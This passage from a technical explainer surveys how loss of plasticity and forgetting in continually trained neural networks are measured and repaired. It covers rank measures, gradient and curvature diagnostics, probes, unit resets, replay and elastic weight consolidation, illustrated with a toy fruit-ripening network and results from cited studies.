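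$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The 99% energy rank squares them instead, and counts how many are needed to reach 99% of the total:

$$\text{energy rank} = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} \ge 0.99\Big\}$$

A layer with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 has a different rank under each of three measures. The values' shares of their sum are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy of these shares is 0.639, which gives an effective rank of about 1.9, or roughly two useful directions. Energy rank uses the squares, which are 64, 1 and 1. The first two make up 65/66 of the total, or 98.5%, which falls just short of the threshold, so the third direction also counts and the energy rank is 3. Stable rank divides the sum of the squares by the largest square and gives 1.03.

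The measures don't always move together. If the largest singular value grows from 8 to 20, the effective rank falls to 1.4 and the energy rank falls from 3 to 1. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) uses a 99% rule without the squares, which stays at 3, and calls it "effective rank" too. Readers have to check the formulas before comparing ranks from two papers.

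A falling rank is meant to indicate that units increasingly duplicate each other, like the cloned units in Joudaki and colleagues' trap. But a network can lose rank without losing plasticity, as one with tanh units (a smooth alternative to ReLU) did in a test by Lewandowski and colleagues. A high rank doesn't guarantee that a network is learning, either. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) describes 192 image networks of a plain design, 18 of which kept a high rank throughout training. All 18 failed to learn anything because their gradients had vanished in all 32 layers.

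Rank can also describe how freely a network's outputs can change, by way of the neural tangent kernel. For each input, list how much the output would change per unit change in each weight. For every pair of inputs, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

$$K_{ij} = \langle \nabla_\theta f(x_i),\, \nabla_\theta f(x_j) \rangle$$

In the packing shed's network, the list for an apple is (1, 1) and the list for a pear is (1, 0), as long as the predictions are positive. The kernel is therefore

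$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entry, 1, measures how much a correction for pears also changes the prediction for apples. It equals the diagonal entry for pears, so training on pears moves both predictions by the same amount. This is why the prediction for apples fell from 4 weeks to 3 as the one for pears fell from 2 to 1. The kernel's rank is 2, so the network can still set the two predictions independently. When both weights are −1, every slope is zero and the rank is 0.

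The full kernel has an entry for every pair of training examples, so Lyle and colleagues computed it on batches of 64. They compared three networks that had lost plasticity in different ways. One had learned regression targets with a very large average. The other two, built with different kinds of unit, had memorised successive sets of random labels. In all three, the off-diagonal part of the kernel was close to a low-rank matrix, so different kinds of damage can produce similar structure in the kernel. This measurement is more awkward for classifiers, because each class has its own output and its own list of slopes.

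### Diagnostics that need labels

None of these measures depends on the network's next task. Wang and colleagues prove that a checkpoint can have a high rank by several of them and still be unable to learn a particular task. The gradient of the loss does depend on the task, because the loss compares predictions with labels.

The gradient norm is the length of the list of slopes. For the shed's fresh network on apples, both slopes are −6 and the norm is about 8.5. For the network with dead weights it is 0. Unfortunately, it is also close to 0 for a network that has almost finished learning. Wang and colleagues therefore divide its square by the loss, and call the result gradient strength:

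$$S = \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{L}$$

The fresh network has a strength of 72/9 = 8. When its prediction reaches 3.9 weeks, the gradient norm has fallen to 0.28, but the strength is still 0.08/0.01 = 8. The dead network has a strength of 0/16 = 0, so the ratio separates a network that is stuck from one that is nearly done.

Training usually estimates the gradient from a small batch, and a strong gradient is little use if the batches disagree. Wang and colleagues measure this as gradient reliability, where *V* is the variance of the batch gradients around the true one:

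$$R = \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + V}$$

If the variance is three times the squared norm, reliability is 1/4. Multiplying strength by reliability gives "optimisation readiness", a measure designed to forecast trainability.

Curvature describes how the slopes change as the weights move. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature in one direction, and the largest is the sharpness. Gradient descent generally overshoots when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness. For network A in the earlier example, the sharpness is 3, so the learning rate limit is 0.67. For network C, the sharpness is about 100 and the limit is 0.02, so the learning rate of 0.1 was five times too large.

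The rank of the Hessian is the number of directions with noticeable curvature. Lewandowski and colleagues measured it at the start of each new task, and on four image benchmarks it fell as the networks lost plasticity. Researchers have again used several formulas for it. *Continual Learning with Query-Only Attention* (2025) applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues, but the formula as written fails when an eigenvalue is negative. Network A's eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the second one's share of their sum is −0.5, which has no real logarithm.

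A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so nearly everyone approximates it. Lewandowski and colleagues take the gradient for each of a small number of examples and compare the gradients in pairs. With 128 examples, this gives a 128-by-128 matrix. Its rank can't exceed 128, so they report it as a fraction of the maximum and look only at its trend. Sharpness takes even less computation to estimate. In *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025) update their estimate at every training step with negligible extra computation. They also track its volatility, the squared distance of the latest (rescaled) sharpness from its running average, divided by that average. When volatility is high, a step size that was recently safe may no longer be safe.

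| Diagnostic | Data needed | Approximate cost | Failure it is meant to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | None | Far less than a training step | Weights so large that updates overshoot or have little effect |
| Dormant-unit score | Inputs | One forward pass | Units that contribute nothing |
| Effective rank, 99% energy rank | Inputs | One forward pass and one matrix decomposition per layer | Units that duplicate each other |
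| Rank of the neural tangent kernel | Inputs | One gradient per input, for each output | Predictions that cannot change independently |
| Gradient norm, gradient strength | Inputs and labels | One forward and one backward pass | Training that has stalled |
| Curvature: sharpness, Hessian rank | Inputs and labels | A few extra passes for sharpness; one gradient per example for approximate rank | Steps that overshoot; too few directions to learn in |

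The division between the two groups isn't strict. In their 2023 study, Lyle and colleagues obtained a Hessian without labels by using the network's current outputs, shifted by random amounts, as targets. This gives the curvature for an arbitrary new task, which may differ from the curvature for the real one. *FIRE* measures, without any data, how far each weight matrix is from one that preserves lengths and angles. Its theorems link a small deviation to lower curvature, a higher effective rank and fewer dormant units.

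### Measuring by probe

All these numbers are indirect. The direct way to find out whether a network can still learn is to teach it something. In a probe, engineers copy the checkpoint, train the copy briefly on a chosen task, record how far the loss falls, and then throw the copy away. Wang and colleagues express the result as a relative gain after *k* steps:

$$G^{(k)} = \frac{L(\theta_0) - \mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta_k)]}{L(\theta_0)}$$

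The shed's fresh network cut its loss on apples from 9 to 3.24 in one step, a gain of 0.64. The dead network's loss stayed at 16, so its gain was 0. Dividing the drop in loss by the starting loss lets engineers compare checkpoints that start at different distances from the answer.

Lyle and colleagues built a more general probe for their 2023 study. Every 5,000 steps they paused training, copied the network and trained the copy for 2,000 steps to reproduce a random function of its inputs. They repeated this with 10 different functions, then resumed the main training from the saved weights. They made each function by passing the output of a freshly initialised network through a rapidly oscillating sine wave, so that it had no easy pattern. They centred the targets on the current network's average prediction, because a trained agent's predictions drift away from zero and targets centred on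 zero would have given a fresh network an unfair advantage.

The probe's learning curves were more informative than the final losses alone. The curves became shallower and more erratic as training went on, so the networks were making slower progress rather than getting trapped. Trapped networks would have produced curves that dropped quickly and then levelled off at a high loss. The method requires a lot of computation, because ten runs of 2,000 steps add 20,000 probe steps to every 5,000 steps of real training.

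The copy also needs to include the optimiser's state, because a probe that copied the weights but started with a fresh optimiser would miss the danger that state can pose. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides a running average of recent slopes by the square root of a slower running average of their squares. When the task changes abruptly, the slopes jump, the first average catches up before the second, and the next steps are far too large. In one of Lyle and colleagues' experiments, this left most of a network's ReLU units dead.

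The engineers must also decide what counts as success. A network can lose trainability, the ability to reduce its loss on training examples, or it can keep that ability but do worse on examples it has not seen. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that better accuracy on unseen examples can be mistaken for restored plasticity. The researchers trained an image network on a tenth of the data for 1,000 passes and then on all of it, with and without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. Dropout raised the final accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, but it also raised the accuracy of networks trained on all the data from the start by 10.1 points. Those networks had no lost plasticity to recover, so almost all the benefit was ordinary better generalisation. On a memorisation task, more dropout made the loss of trainability worse.

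### Checking the instrument

Before acting on a diagnostic, people need to know how much it varies when the network has not changed. The simplest check is to measure the same checkpoint again with a different batch of inputs. If the shed's count of dormant units varies between 8 and 15 from tray to tray, a rise from 8 to 12 over a season is no reason to reset anything. Probe results also vary with the order of the training examples, and Wang and colleagues averaged 128 runs from each checkpoint to reduce this variation.

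Repeating the whole training run tests whether the effect itself is real. Dohare and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiment 30 times for each learning rate, with different sequences of tasks. One of them also reproduced the experiment independently to check that a programming error hadn't caused the decline in accuracy.

Engineers can detect a consistently wrong instrument, which repeated measurements would miss, by making a change whose effect they already know and checking whether the measurement changes as expected. Sokar and colleagues trained one image network with fixed labels and another with labels that they shuffled from time to time. The share of dormant units fell in the network with fixed labels and rose in the other, jumping sharply at each shuffle. A stricter test varies the size of the change. In their 2024 study, Lyle and colleagues trained networks to predict random numbers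 with a constant added to each, then gave the networks a new set of numbers to learn. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the new set. A probe that registered no difference between a small constant and a large one would be too coarse to use.

The score should also be tested with a change that ought not to matter. If we multiply the incoming weights of the unit with a mean activation of 0.02 by 50 and divide its outgoing weights by 50, the network's answers stay exactly the same, but the unit's mean activation is now 1.00 and the layer has no dormant units. It's debatable whether the score is wrong here, because under plain gradient descent the unit's outgoing weights will now learn faster, so the score reflects a real difference. But it would be a mistake to say that the unit was useless before the change and useful after it.

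Engineers can check an approximate diagnostic against the exact value in a case small enough to compute. Lewandowski and colleagues shrank the digit images until they could calculate the full Hessian, then compared its rank with three estimates that take less computation. Their own estimate was very close during the first few tasks, when plasticity was falling. It later became less accurate, though it still followed the trend, so an operator would have to trust it least on the networks that had deteriorated most.

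### A case for one measurement

Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that one diagnostic matters more than the rest. In their account, which dates from 2025, a network stops learning because most of the Hessian's eigenvalues have shrunk towards zero by the time a new task begins. They call this shrinkage spectral collapse.

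The packing shed shows the mechanism. Suppose the staff train on apples and pears together, with a learning rate η of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. The tangent kernel above has eigenvalues of about 2.62 and 0.38. Each gradient step multiplies the error in each eigenvector's direction by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. After 20 steps, only 0.2% of the error in the first direction is left, but 46% remains in the second. Prakash and colleagues turn this into a threshold. If the error has to shrink to a fraction γ of its original size within *K* steps, the eigenvalue must satisfy

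$$\lambda \;\ge\; \epsilon = \frac{1 - \gamma^{1/K}}{\eta}$$

For a reduction to a tenth in 20 steps, ε is about 1.09, and only one of the shed's two directions qualifies. The ε-rank is the number of eigenvalues that reach the threshold. For a simplified network whose ReLU units never switch on or off, Prakash and colleagues prove that training can succeed only if very little of the starting error lies in the slow directions. They also show that the kernel, when weighted by the curvature of the loss, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Gauss–Newton matrix, a standard approximation to the Hessian. This links two diagnostics that other researchers had treated separately.

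They tested the idea on four streams: digits whose pixels are reshuffled for each task, Dohare and colleagues' ImageNet and CIFAR-100 streams, and a simulated ant walking on ground whose friction keeps changing. With ordinary training on ImageNet, the spectrum had a broad spread of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50. By task 300 most of them had collapsed, leaving a few isolated ones. Checkpoints with a higher ε-rank at the start of a task tended to reach higher accuracy by the end of it. They also proved that shuffling the digits' pixels leaves the kernel unchanged in an infinitely wide network of the simplified kind. The shuffled tasks are therefore equally learnable, which suggests that the network's training history caused the collapse.

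Prakash and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse by adding two terms to the loss, a penalty on large weights and a reward for high effective rank. The combination kept the spectrum broad and maintained plasticity on all four streams, whereas without it the spectrum narrowed and learning failed. Continual backpropagation, Dohare and colleagues' method of resetting little-used units, also kept the spectrum broad.

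Rewarding effective rank alone failed on every stream, while the weight penalty alone worked on most streams but failed on ImageNet. The penalty also complicates the measurement. If the loss includes it, it adds the same positive constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so the rank would rise even if the network had not become any better at learning. Lewandowski and colleagues avoided this problem by always measuring the Hessian of the loss without the penalty.

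The strongest evidence against relying on Hessian rank alone comes from Baveja and colleagues, who trained small networks to memorise 40 successive sets of random digit labels. A network with a weight penalty kept a high Hessian rank while its accuracy fell to chance, about 10%. Another network had a similar rank but stayed about 65% accurate, using a regulariser that kept its weights close to their original distribution. They found similar contradictions for sharpness, weight norm and gradient norm. In the network with the weight penalty, the sharpness became more volatile before accuracy fell.

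The two findings are compatible. Prakash and colleagues proved that a network can't learn a new task without enough fast directions, but having them doesn't guarantee that it will, since noisy gradients or unstable steps can still ruin the training. A low ε-rank is therefore a good reason to worry, while a high one is only weak reassurance. Prakash and colleagues describe their causal claim as empirical and have not yet tested their method on language models.

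### Measuring what has been forgotten

The diagnostics so far concern the ability to learn. Forgetting needs measurements of its own.

If the operator has kept the old data, forgetting can be measured mostly by retesting the network on it and reporting either the drop from its best past accuracy or its worst accuracy since the task ended. The operator has to know which examples belong to which task, so *Query-Only Attention* uses known task boundaries when it measures forgetting, though it leaves them unknown when it measures plasticity. A network that scores low on an old task may still retain some memory of it. To check, engineers retrain only the output layer of a copy on the old task and see how quickly accuracy returns.

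The old data are often gone because of privacy rules, expired licences or the cost of storage. The operator then needs a substitute, and the obvious ones are poor. The distance between the old and new weights is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for the direction of the change. After the apple season, both of the shed's weights were 2. Changing them to 1 and 2 moves them a distance of 1 and makes the apple prediction wrong by a week. Changing them to 1 and 3 moves them farther, a distance of 1.4, but leaves the apple prediction unchanged.

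Another option is to keep the old checkpoint and compare its answers with the new network's on whatever inputs are arriving now. In pear season, the old network predicts 2 weeks for a pear and the new one predicts 1, which is the change the staff wanted. Without some old inputs, the comparison can't distinguish learning from forgetting. A stored tray of unlabelled apples would be enough to show that the apple prediction had changed.

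A better substitute is to save the curvature of the old task's loss before deleting the data. Near a well-learned solution, a change Δθ in the weights raises the old loss by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H_{\text{old}}\,\Delta\theta$$

Peng and colleagues' three factors are based on the same approximation. In the apple example, every entry of the Hessian is 2. The estimated rise in loss is 1 for the move to weights of 1 and 2, and 0 for the move to 1 and 3. Both estimates are exact because this loss is quadratic.

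The full matrix is too big to store for a large network. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method for limiting forgetting, keeps only an estimate of the diagonal, which measures how much each weight matters on its own. For the move to 1 and 3, the diagonal alone predicts a rise of 2 that doesn't happen, because it doesn't capture how an increase in one weight can offset a decrease in the other. Engineers can discover errors like this only by comparing the substitute with a real retest before they delete the old data.

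## Intervening, and what the result says about the cause

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's weights, optimiser, data or learning rate, made to prevent or repair a failure. It can also test what caused the failure. If the network learns again after engineers repair one suspected part, that part probably contributed to the failure.

Remedies for lost plasticity mostly restore something the network had when it was new, while remedies for forgetting preserve something from earlier tasks.

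| Method | Trigger | What it changes | Rule | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | Fixed interval | All weights and the optimiser's state | Draw fresh random weights | Performance collapses until the network relearns |
| Shrink and perturb | Every step, or a fixed interval | All weights | Shrink them slightly and add noise | Useful weights get the same noise as useless ones |
| ReDo | Low activity at a scheduled check | Dormant units | Fresh incoming weights, outgoing weights of 0 | It can erase units that are still learning |
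| Continual backpropagation | Fixed replacement rate | The least useful units | As for ReDo | It replaces units even when all are useful |
| Self-normalised resets | A silence too long for that unit | Silent units | As for ReDo | Occasional false alarms |
| Regularisation toward initial weights | None; it acts at every step | All weights | Pull each weight toward its starting value | It resists solutions far from the start |
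| Replay | None; it acts on every batch | The training data | Mix in stored old examples | Storage, computation and privacy costs |
| Elastic weight consolidation | The end of a task | Weights that mattered to old tasks | Penalise movement by importance | The network becomes rigid |

### Fresh weights, in large and small doses

A full reset restores a network's ability to learn but erases everything it has learned. Researchers use it mainly in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), where an agent often keeps a replay buffer, a store of its past experience. The reset network can relearn from the buffer, but the agent performs badly in the meantime. *AltNet* (2025) describes this as impractical for real-world use and avoids it with two networks. One acts while the other learns from past experience, and at fixed intervals the system resets the acting network and puts the other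 in its place.

Shrink and perturb is gentler:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here λ is a number below 1, ε is random noise and σ sets its size. Shrinking stops the weights from growing, and the noise can revive dead units and separate cloned ones. But shrinking also changes predictions. With λ = 0.9, the packing shed's network would rate an apple at 3.6 weeks instead of 4, before any noise. Classifiers are affected less, because only the largest output counts. In a stream of 800 tasks made by shuffling the pixels of digit images, Dohare and colleagues found that shrink and perturb almost eliminated the loss of plasticity, but only with well-chosen settings. Too much noise made the loss of plasticity much worse, and too little had no effect.

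ReDo, Sokar and colleagues' method, resets only dormant units. At each scheduled check, it gives them new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to 0. If a unit was completely dead, resetting it doesn't change the network's outputs, and the new unit affects the next layer only after training moves its outgoing weights away from 0.

Continual backpropagation spreads the resets out over time. It has four settings: a learning rate, a replacement rate ρ (for example 0.0001), a decay rate η (0.99) and a maturity threshold *m* (100 updates). For each training example, the algorithm runs these steps:

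1. Pass the example through the network, compute the loss and take an ordinary gradient step.
2. Add 1 to the age $a_i$ of every hidden unit.
3. Update each unit's running average activation, $f_i \leftarrow \eta f_i + (1-\eta)h_i$. Divide it by $1-\eta^{a_i}$, because the average started at 0, and call the result $\hat f_i$.
4. Compute the unit's present usefulness $y_i$ from the formula below, and update its utility, $u_i \leftarrow \eta u_i + (1-\eta)y_i$. Correct the utility in the same way.
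5. In each layer, consider the units older than *m*, and select a fraction ρ of them with the lowest utility.
6. Add each selected unit's average contribution to the constants in the next layer. Then draw new incoming weights from the original random distribution and set the outgoing weights to 0.
7. Set the unit's age, average activation and utility to 0.

$$y_i = \frac{|h_i - \hat f_i|\;\sum_k |w^{\text{out}}_{ik}|}{\sum_j |w^{\text{in}}_{ji}|}$$

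The numerator is large when the unit's output varies and the next layer gives it large weights. A unit that always outputs 3 has a utility of 0, because a constant in the next layer can replace it. The denominator favours units with small incoming weights, which can change their function faster. The maturity threshold is necessary because a new unit has outgoing weights of 0, so its utility is also 0 and it would otherwise be immediately eligible for replacement again.

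In a layer of 2,000 units, a replacement rate of 0.0001 means one new unit every five examples. On the shuffled digits, ordinary training left up to 25% of units dead after 800 tasks, while continual backpropagation left almost none dead and did not lose accuracy. On the ImageNet pairs, continual backpropagation was more accurate on the 5,000th task than on the first.

### How long a silence is too long

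ReDo and continual backpropagation both rank a unit against others in its layer. Some healthy units respond only to rare inputs, however, so a silence that would be alarming in one unit is normal in another. Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, compare each unit with its own past. Their algorithm counts the inputs since the unit last fired and estimates its usual firing rate *p* from its recent gaps. If inputs arrive independently, a healthy unit stays silent for *a* inputs in a row with probability $(1-p)^a$. The algorithm resets the unit once

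$$(1-p)^a \le \eta$$

where η is now a small chosen threshold. With η = 0.01, a unit that fires on half of all inputs gets a reset after 7 silent inputs, and one that fires on 1% gets a reset after 459. A shared limit of 100 would suit neither. It would react 93 inputs late to the death of the busy unit, while the rare one, when healthy, goes silent for that long more than a third of the time.

Farias and Jozefiak prove that a rule of this form minimises the combined penalty for false alarms, missed deaths and delay, and that a shared limit can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor as the firing rates move apart or the penalty for delay shrinks. But the test restarts each time the unit fires, so at a threshold of 0.01 up to one gap in a hundred leads to a needless reset. If a unit's firing gradually slows, its estimated firing rate falls too, and the test may miss the decline.

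Regularisation toward initial weights, or L2 Init, has no trigger at all. It adds a penalty for distance from the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

Ordinary weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, pulls toward zero instead. That can make units more alike, whereas the random starting weights were diverse.

Farias and Jozefiak tuned each method on five runs and then tested it on five new ones. Their results with plain gradient descent, as average accuracy over the last tenth of the tasks, were:

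| Method | Shuffled digits | Random digit labels | Random photo labels | ImageNet pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 71% | 11% | 18% | 78% |
| Self-normalised resets | 85% | 97% | 99% | 89% |
| Continual backpropagation | 84% | 95% | 96% | 84% |
| ReDo | 83% | 72% | 98% | 87% |
| Weight decay | 82% | 80% | 95% | 83% |
| L2 Init | 83% | 91% | 97% | 83% |
| Shrink and perturb | 83% | 92% | 97% | 85% |

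Nearly every remedy helped a great deal, and the remedies differed much less from each other than from doing nothing. Robustness to the choice of settings may matter more in practice. Making L2 Init, shrink and perturb or continual backpropagation ten times stronger than the best setting lowered accuracy by at least 72 percentage points. Self-normalised resets lost at most 2 points across the range of thresholds tried, with one exception. The optimiser also mattered. With Adam, the accuracy of continual backpropagation fell to 33% on the random photo labels.

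The ranking changed in a transformer, the design behind most language models. Farias and Jozefiak trained a small one on text from *The Tempest*, with the vocabulary shuffled for each of 500 tasks. Over the last 50 tasks, the average loss was 3.01 without intervention, 3.02 with self-normalised resets and 0.31 with weight decay. A transformer's attention layers, which set how much each word draws on the others, contain no units to reset, and their weights kept growing. But weight decay did not stop units in the other layers from dying, and adding resets lowered the loss further, to 0.26. In a model 16 times larger, a third of the units were inactive under weight decay alone, and adding resets cut the loss from 0.41 to 0.33.

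This result is in tension with one of the paper's own theorems. According to the theorem, a single unit can fail to learn a new target despite weight decay if an adversary picks the target after seeing the weights, and resets solve the problem. The proof is sound for one unit, but a transformer has parts that the theorem does not cover.

### Holding on to old tasks

None of these methods prevents forgetting, and a full reset guarantees it. The simplest protection is replay. If the shed's staff train on pears and a stored apple together, the loss is

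$$(w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_1 + w_2 - 4)^2$$

Both terms reach zero at weights of 1 and 3, so the network learns pears without forgetting apples. Training on pears alone had left the weights at 1 and 2.

Replay requires storage and permission to keep the data, and it does not preserve plasticity. The continually trained CIFAR-100 network kept training on all its old classes and still fell behind one trained from scratch. Stored data can also be harmful. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that overfit to noisy early experience because it dominates their replay buffers, and proposes periodic resets.

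Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples once a task is over. At the end of the task, it saves the weights $\theta^*$ and an importance $F_i$ for each one. The importance is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the curvature, usually estimated as the average squared slope of the log-probability that the network assigns to an answer. Training on the next task then minimises

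$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Unimportant weights can move freely, while important ones meet resistance. In the shed, both weights have an importance of 2 after the apple season. With λ = 1, training on pears minimises

$$(w_1-1)^2 + (w_1-2)^2 + (w_2-2)^2$$

The minimum is at weights of 1.5 and 2. The network now predicts 1.5 weeks for pears and 3.5 for apples. Both predictions are off by half a week, even though weights of 1 and 3 would make both correct. The error comes from keeping only the diagonal. A larger λ would make the prediction for apples more accurate and the one for pears less accurate.

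The method also requires identifying when each task ends. Its penalties accumulate with each new task, which risks making the protection too firm, a problem DARPA's driving team had to correct by loosening theirs.

### On a schedule or on a signal

Most resets happen at a fixed interval that someone has to choose, and the best interval may change during training. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, agents lost most plasticity very early, and the drop after each periodic reset was smaller than the one before. This suggests resetting often at the start and less often later. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) updates its measure of each unit's utility at every step, but applies resets only at fixed intervals and limits their strength.

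*Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (2024) compares resets triggered by measurement with resets at fixed intervals, in models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled inputs while in use. The fixed-interval method, RDumb, varied in accuracy with the interval chosen, because early resets interrupted useful adaptation and late ones let errors build up. Resets triggered by measurement did about as well as RDumb with its best interval. Their main advantage was therefore that an operator doesn't have to choose an interval, which can't be tuned on inputs that haven't arrived.

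Some methods reset units on a fixed schedule and use a measurement to choose which ones. In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) simulated three drones that provide mobile coverage after a disaster. One small network controls all three, and the users' needs change in phases, with eight switches. Every 200 training steps, PRIME resets only the units that have both low activity and a small gradient. Its average reward over the middle half of episodes was 72.6, against 58.1 for the same network without resets.

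In these main runs, PRIME also made an extra sweep of resets at each phase switch. Without the extra sweeps it scored 75.3, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that PRIME needs no signal about when the surroundings change. However, each phase lasted 256,000 steps, an exact multiple of the 200-step interval between checks, so a scheduled check still coincided with every switch. When they changed the interval to 211 steps, which broke the alignment, the score fell to 55.8, slightly worse than with no resets. This suggests that timing mattered, but the evidence is weak because each setting had only two runs, and the two at 211 steps differed widely.

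### Repairs as experiments

Suppose the shed's count of dormant units rises as the network gets slower at learning. The dormant units may be causing the slowdown, or oversized gradient steps may be causing both. To find out, engineers can make three copies of one checkpoint. They leave the first alone, reset the dormant units in the second, and reset the same number of randomly chosen units in the third. They then train all three on the same new task, with the examples in the same order.

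If only the copy with the targeted repair recovers, that supports the diagnosis. If the random resets work equally well, something other than dormancy was the problem. Engineers also need to repeat the other measurements after the repair to check that it changed the suspected cause and little else.

Lyle and colleagues made an early attempt at this kind of reasoning in 2023. In one experiment, they started with two identical networks and gave them updates of equal size. One network followed the gradient while the other moved at random. The loss became sharper for both, but its largest curvatures grew much faster in the network that followed the gradient. Examples began to interfere with each other only in that network, so that improving the answer to one worsened the answer to another. The direction of movement therefore mattered, and moving away from the starting weights was not enough to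 explain the damage.

They also returned to the network whose units had died from Adam's oversized steps. They kept the task the same but made Adam's slower running average update faster and enlarged the small constant it adds to the divisor. The network then avoided the collapse, which is good evidence that the oversized steps caused it in that network.

Their best-known result is less direct. Across their 128 agents, the rank of the weights, the rank of the activations and the number of inactive units, like the size of the weights, each rose with plasticity in one learning problem and fell with it in another. They reasoned that a real cause should have a consistent effect, and ruled all four out. This does exclude each of them as a universal explanation. But the agents differed in tasks, images and optimisers, and nobody changed the weight size or the number of inactive units alone, so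 inactive units could still be the cause in one network and large weights in another.

Lyle and colleagues then compared remedies in four network designs. Layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations to a standard average and spread, was among the best, and in some cases it helped more than resetting the last layer. It also raised scores across 57 Atari games, although they could not be certain that better plasticity was the reason. But when Farias and Jozefiak added layer normalisation to networks memorising random digit labels, accuracy reached only 14%, compared with 11% without it. A remedy that works in one setting may fail in another because the networks have different faults.

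*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same logic to forgetting in language models. It distinguished collisions, in which a few training examples strongly contradict the model's confident predictions, from erosion, in which many small updates push the model's behaviour in the same direction, and predicted that each would respond to a different repair.

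To counter collisions, they skipped the most contradictory tokens. They scored each token by the squared distance between the correct answer and the model's predicted probabilities, which approaches 2 when the model is certain of a different answer. Skipping tokens that scored above 1.5 or 1.8 protected general abilities and changed the score on newly learned mathematics by at most 2.6 points. It did little against erosion, which they measured as the drop in the probability that the model starts its answer to a multiple-choice question with a letter, as instructed, rather than a worked solution.

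For erosion, they changed the labels in the mathematics training from "Question" and "Answer" to "Problem" and "Result", so that the new habit would attach to a different format. Llama-3.2-3B had followed the letter-only instruction nearly 100% of the time before training. This rate fell to 45% after training in the same format as the multiple-choice questions, but was 99.5% after training with the new labels. The two repairs were not perfectly separate, because skipping every token above 1.0 also reduced erosion in one model, though that model then learned no mathematics.

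### Tracing slow learning to the output layer

Ren and colleagues also looked for the source of lost plasticity. A language model's output layer turns its final internal vector into a score for every possible next token. During training, the correction signal passes back through this layer before it reaches the rest of the network. If the layer has adapted to one kind of text, it may transmit the signals of other tasks only weakly. They measured the transmission for a task $\mathcal D$ as

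$$R_{\mathcal D} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert W^{\top} g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right]$$

Here *W* is the output layer's weight matrix and *g* is the difference between the correct token and the predicted probabilities. A layer that triples a signal on its way back has a transmission of 9, and one that halves it has 0.25.

Researchers trained models on about 100 million tokens of medical research text and saved checkpoints along the way. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint on mathematics, programming and general questions. Transmission declined across checkpoints for these three tasks, and later checkpoints learned them more slowly. Neither change occurred for medical text. Turning weight decay on or off made almost no difference to transmission, so a general shrinking of the weights did not cause the decline.

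So far they had only a correlation. To test the cause, they restored the original output layer in each trained model, left the other layers unchanged, and fine-tuned again. They measured the gain as the percentage reduction in the area under the loss curve, which reflects both faster learning and a lower final loss. The restored models recovered part of their lost ability to learn. Restoring the last four layers as well added only a modest further gain. The models and tasks whose transmission had fallen most tended to gain most, with a rank correlation of 0.83 overall (1 would mean an identical order) and 0.73 for tasks unlike the training text.

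The repair is better evidence than a correlation between transmission and slow learning, because it touched one layer and helped. The correlation pools several checkpoints from each training run, so longer training could lower transmission and leave more to recover without the one causing the other. But putting back the old layer also changes more than transmission, including the size of the layer's weights and how well it fits the layers below. Ren and colleagues describe the output layer as an important source of lost plasticity but not the only one. They don't recommend using the repair, since it may discard skills the model has learned.

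### Choosing the units, or choosing the repair

Qiu and colleagues tested separately which units PRIME selects and what it does to them. When they kept the selection but added random noise to the chosen units instead of resetting them, the score was 74.4, about the same as PRIME's 72.6. When they kept the resets but selected units by low activity alone, the score dropped to 39.4, far below the 58.1 that the network scored without resets. The gradient check explains the difference. In one layer of the unrepaired network, about 45% of units had low activity but only 17% had small gradients, so many of the apparently idle units were still learning.

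This comparison overstates PRIME's advantage, however, because it used an activity threshold of 0.5, which counts a unit as dormant when it is at most half as active as the average for its layer. At a threshold of 0.05, selection by activity alone scored about 69, close to PRIME, so the gradient check may be most useful as protection against a loose threshold. When the users' needs never changed, the network without resets scored best, at 83.4 against PRIME's 78.4, so even careful repairs can lower performance when there is little to fix. The part of the network that controls the drones has only 1,184 weights, and larger networks may behave differently.

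### What a full reset can and cannot reveal

Engineers can test whether a network has lost plasticity by fully resetting it and checking whether its performance improves. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with agents that control simulated bodies, such as a humanoid and a dog. Large networks performed worse than small ones unless the researchers randomly removed a large share of the connections before training. The researchers suspected that these sparse networks kept their plasticity while the dense ones lost it. Resets during training greatly improved the large dense networks, but didn't help the large sparse ones and may have harmed them slightly.

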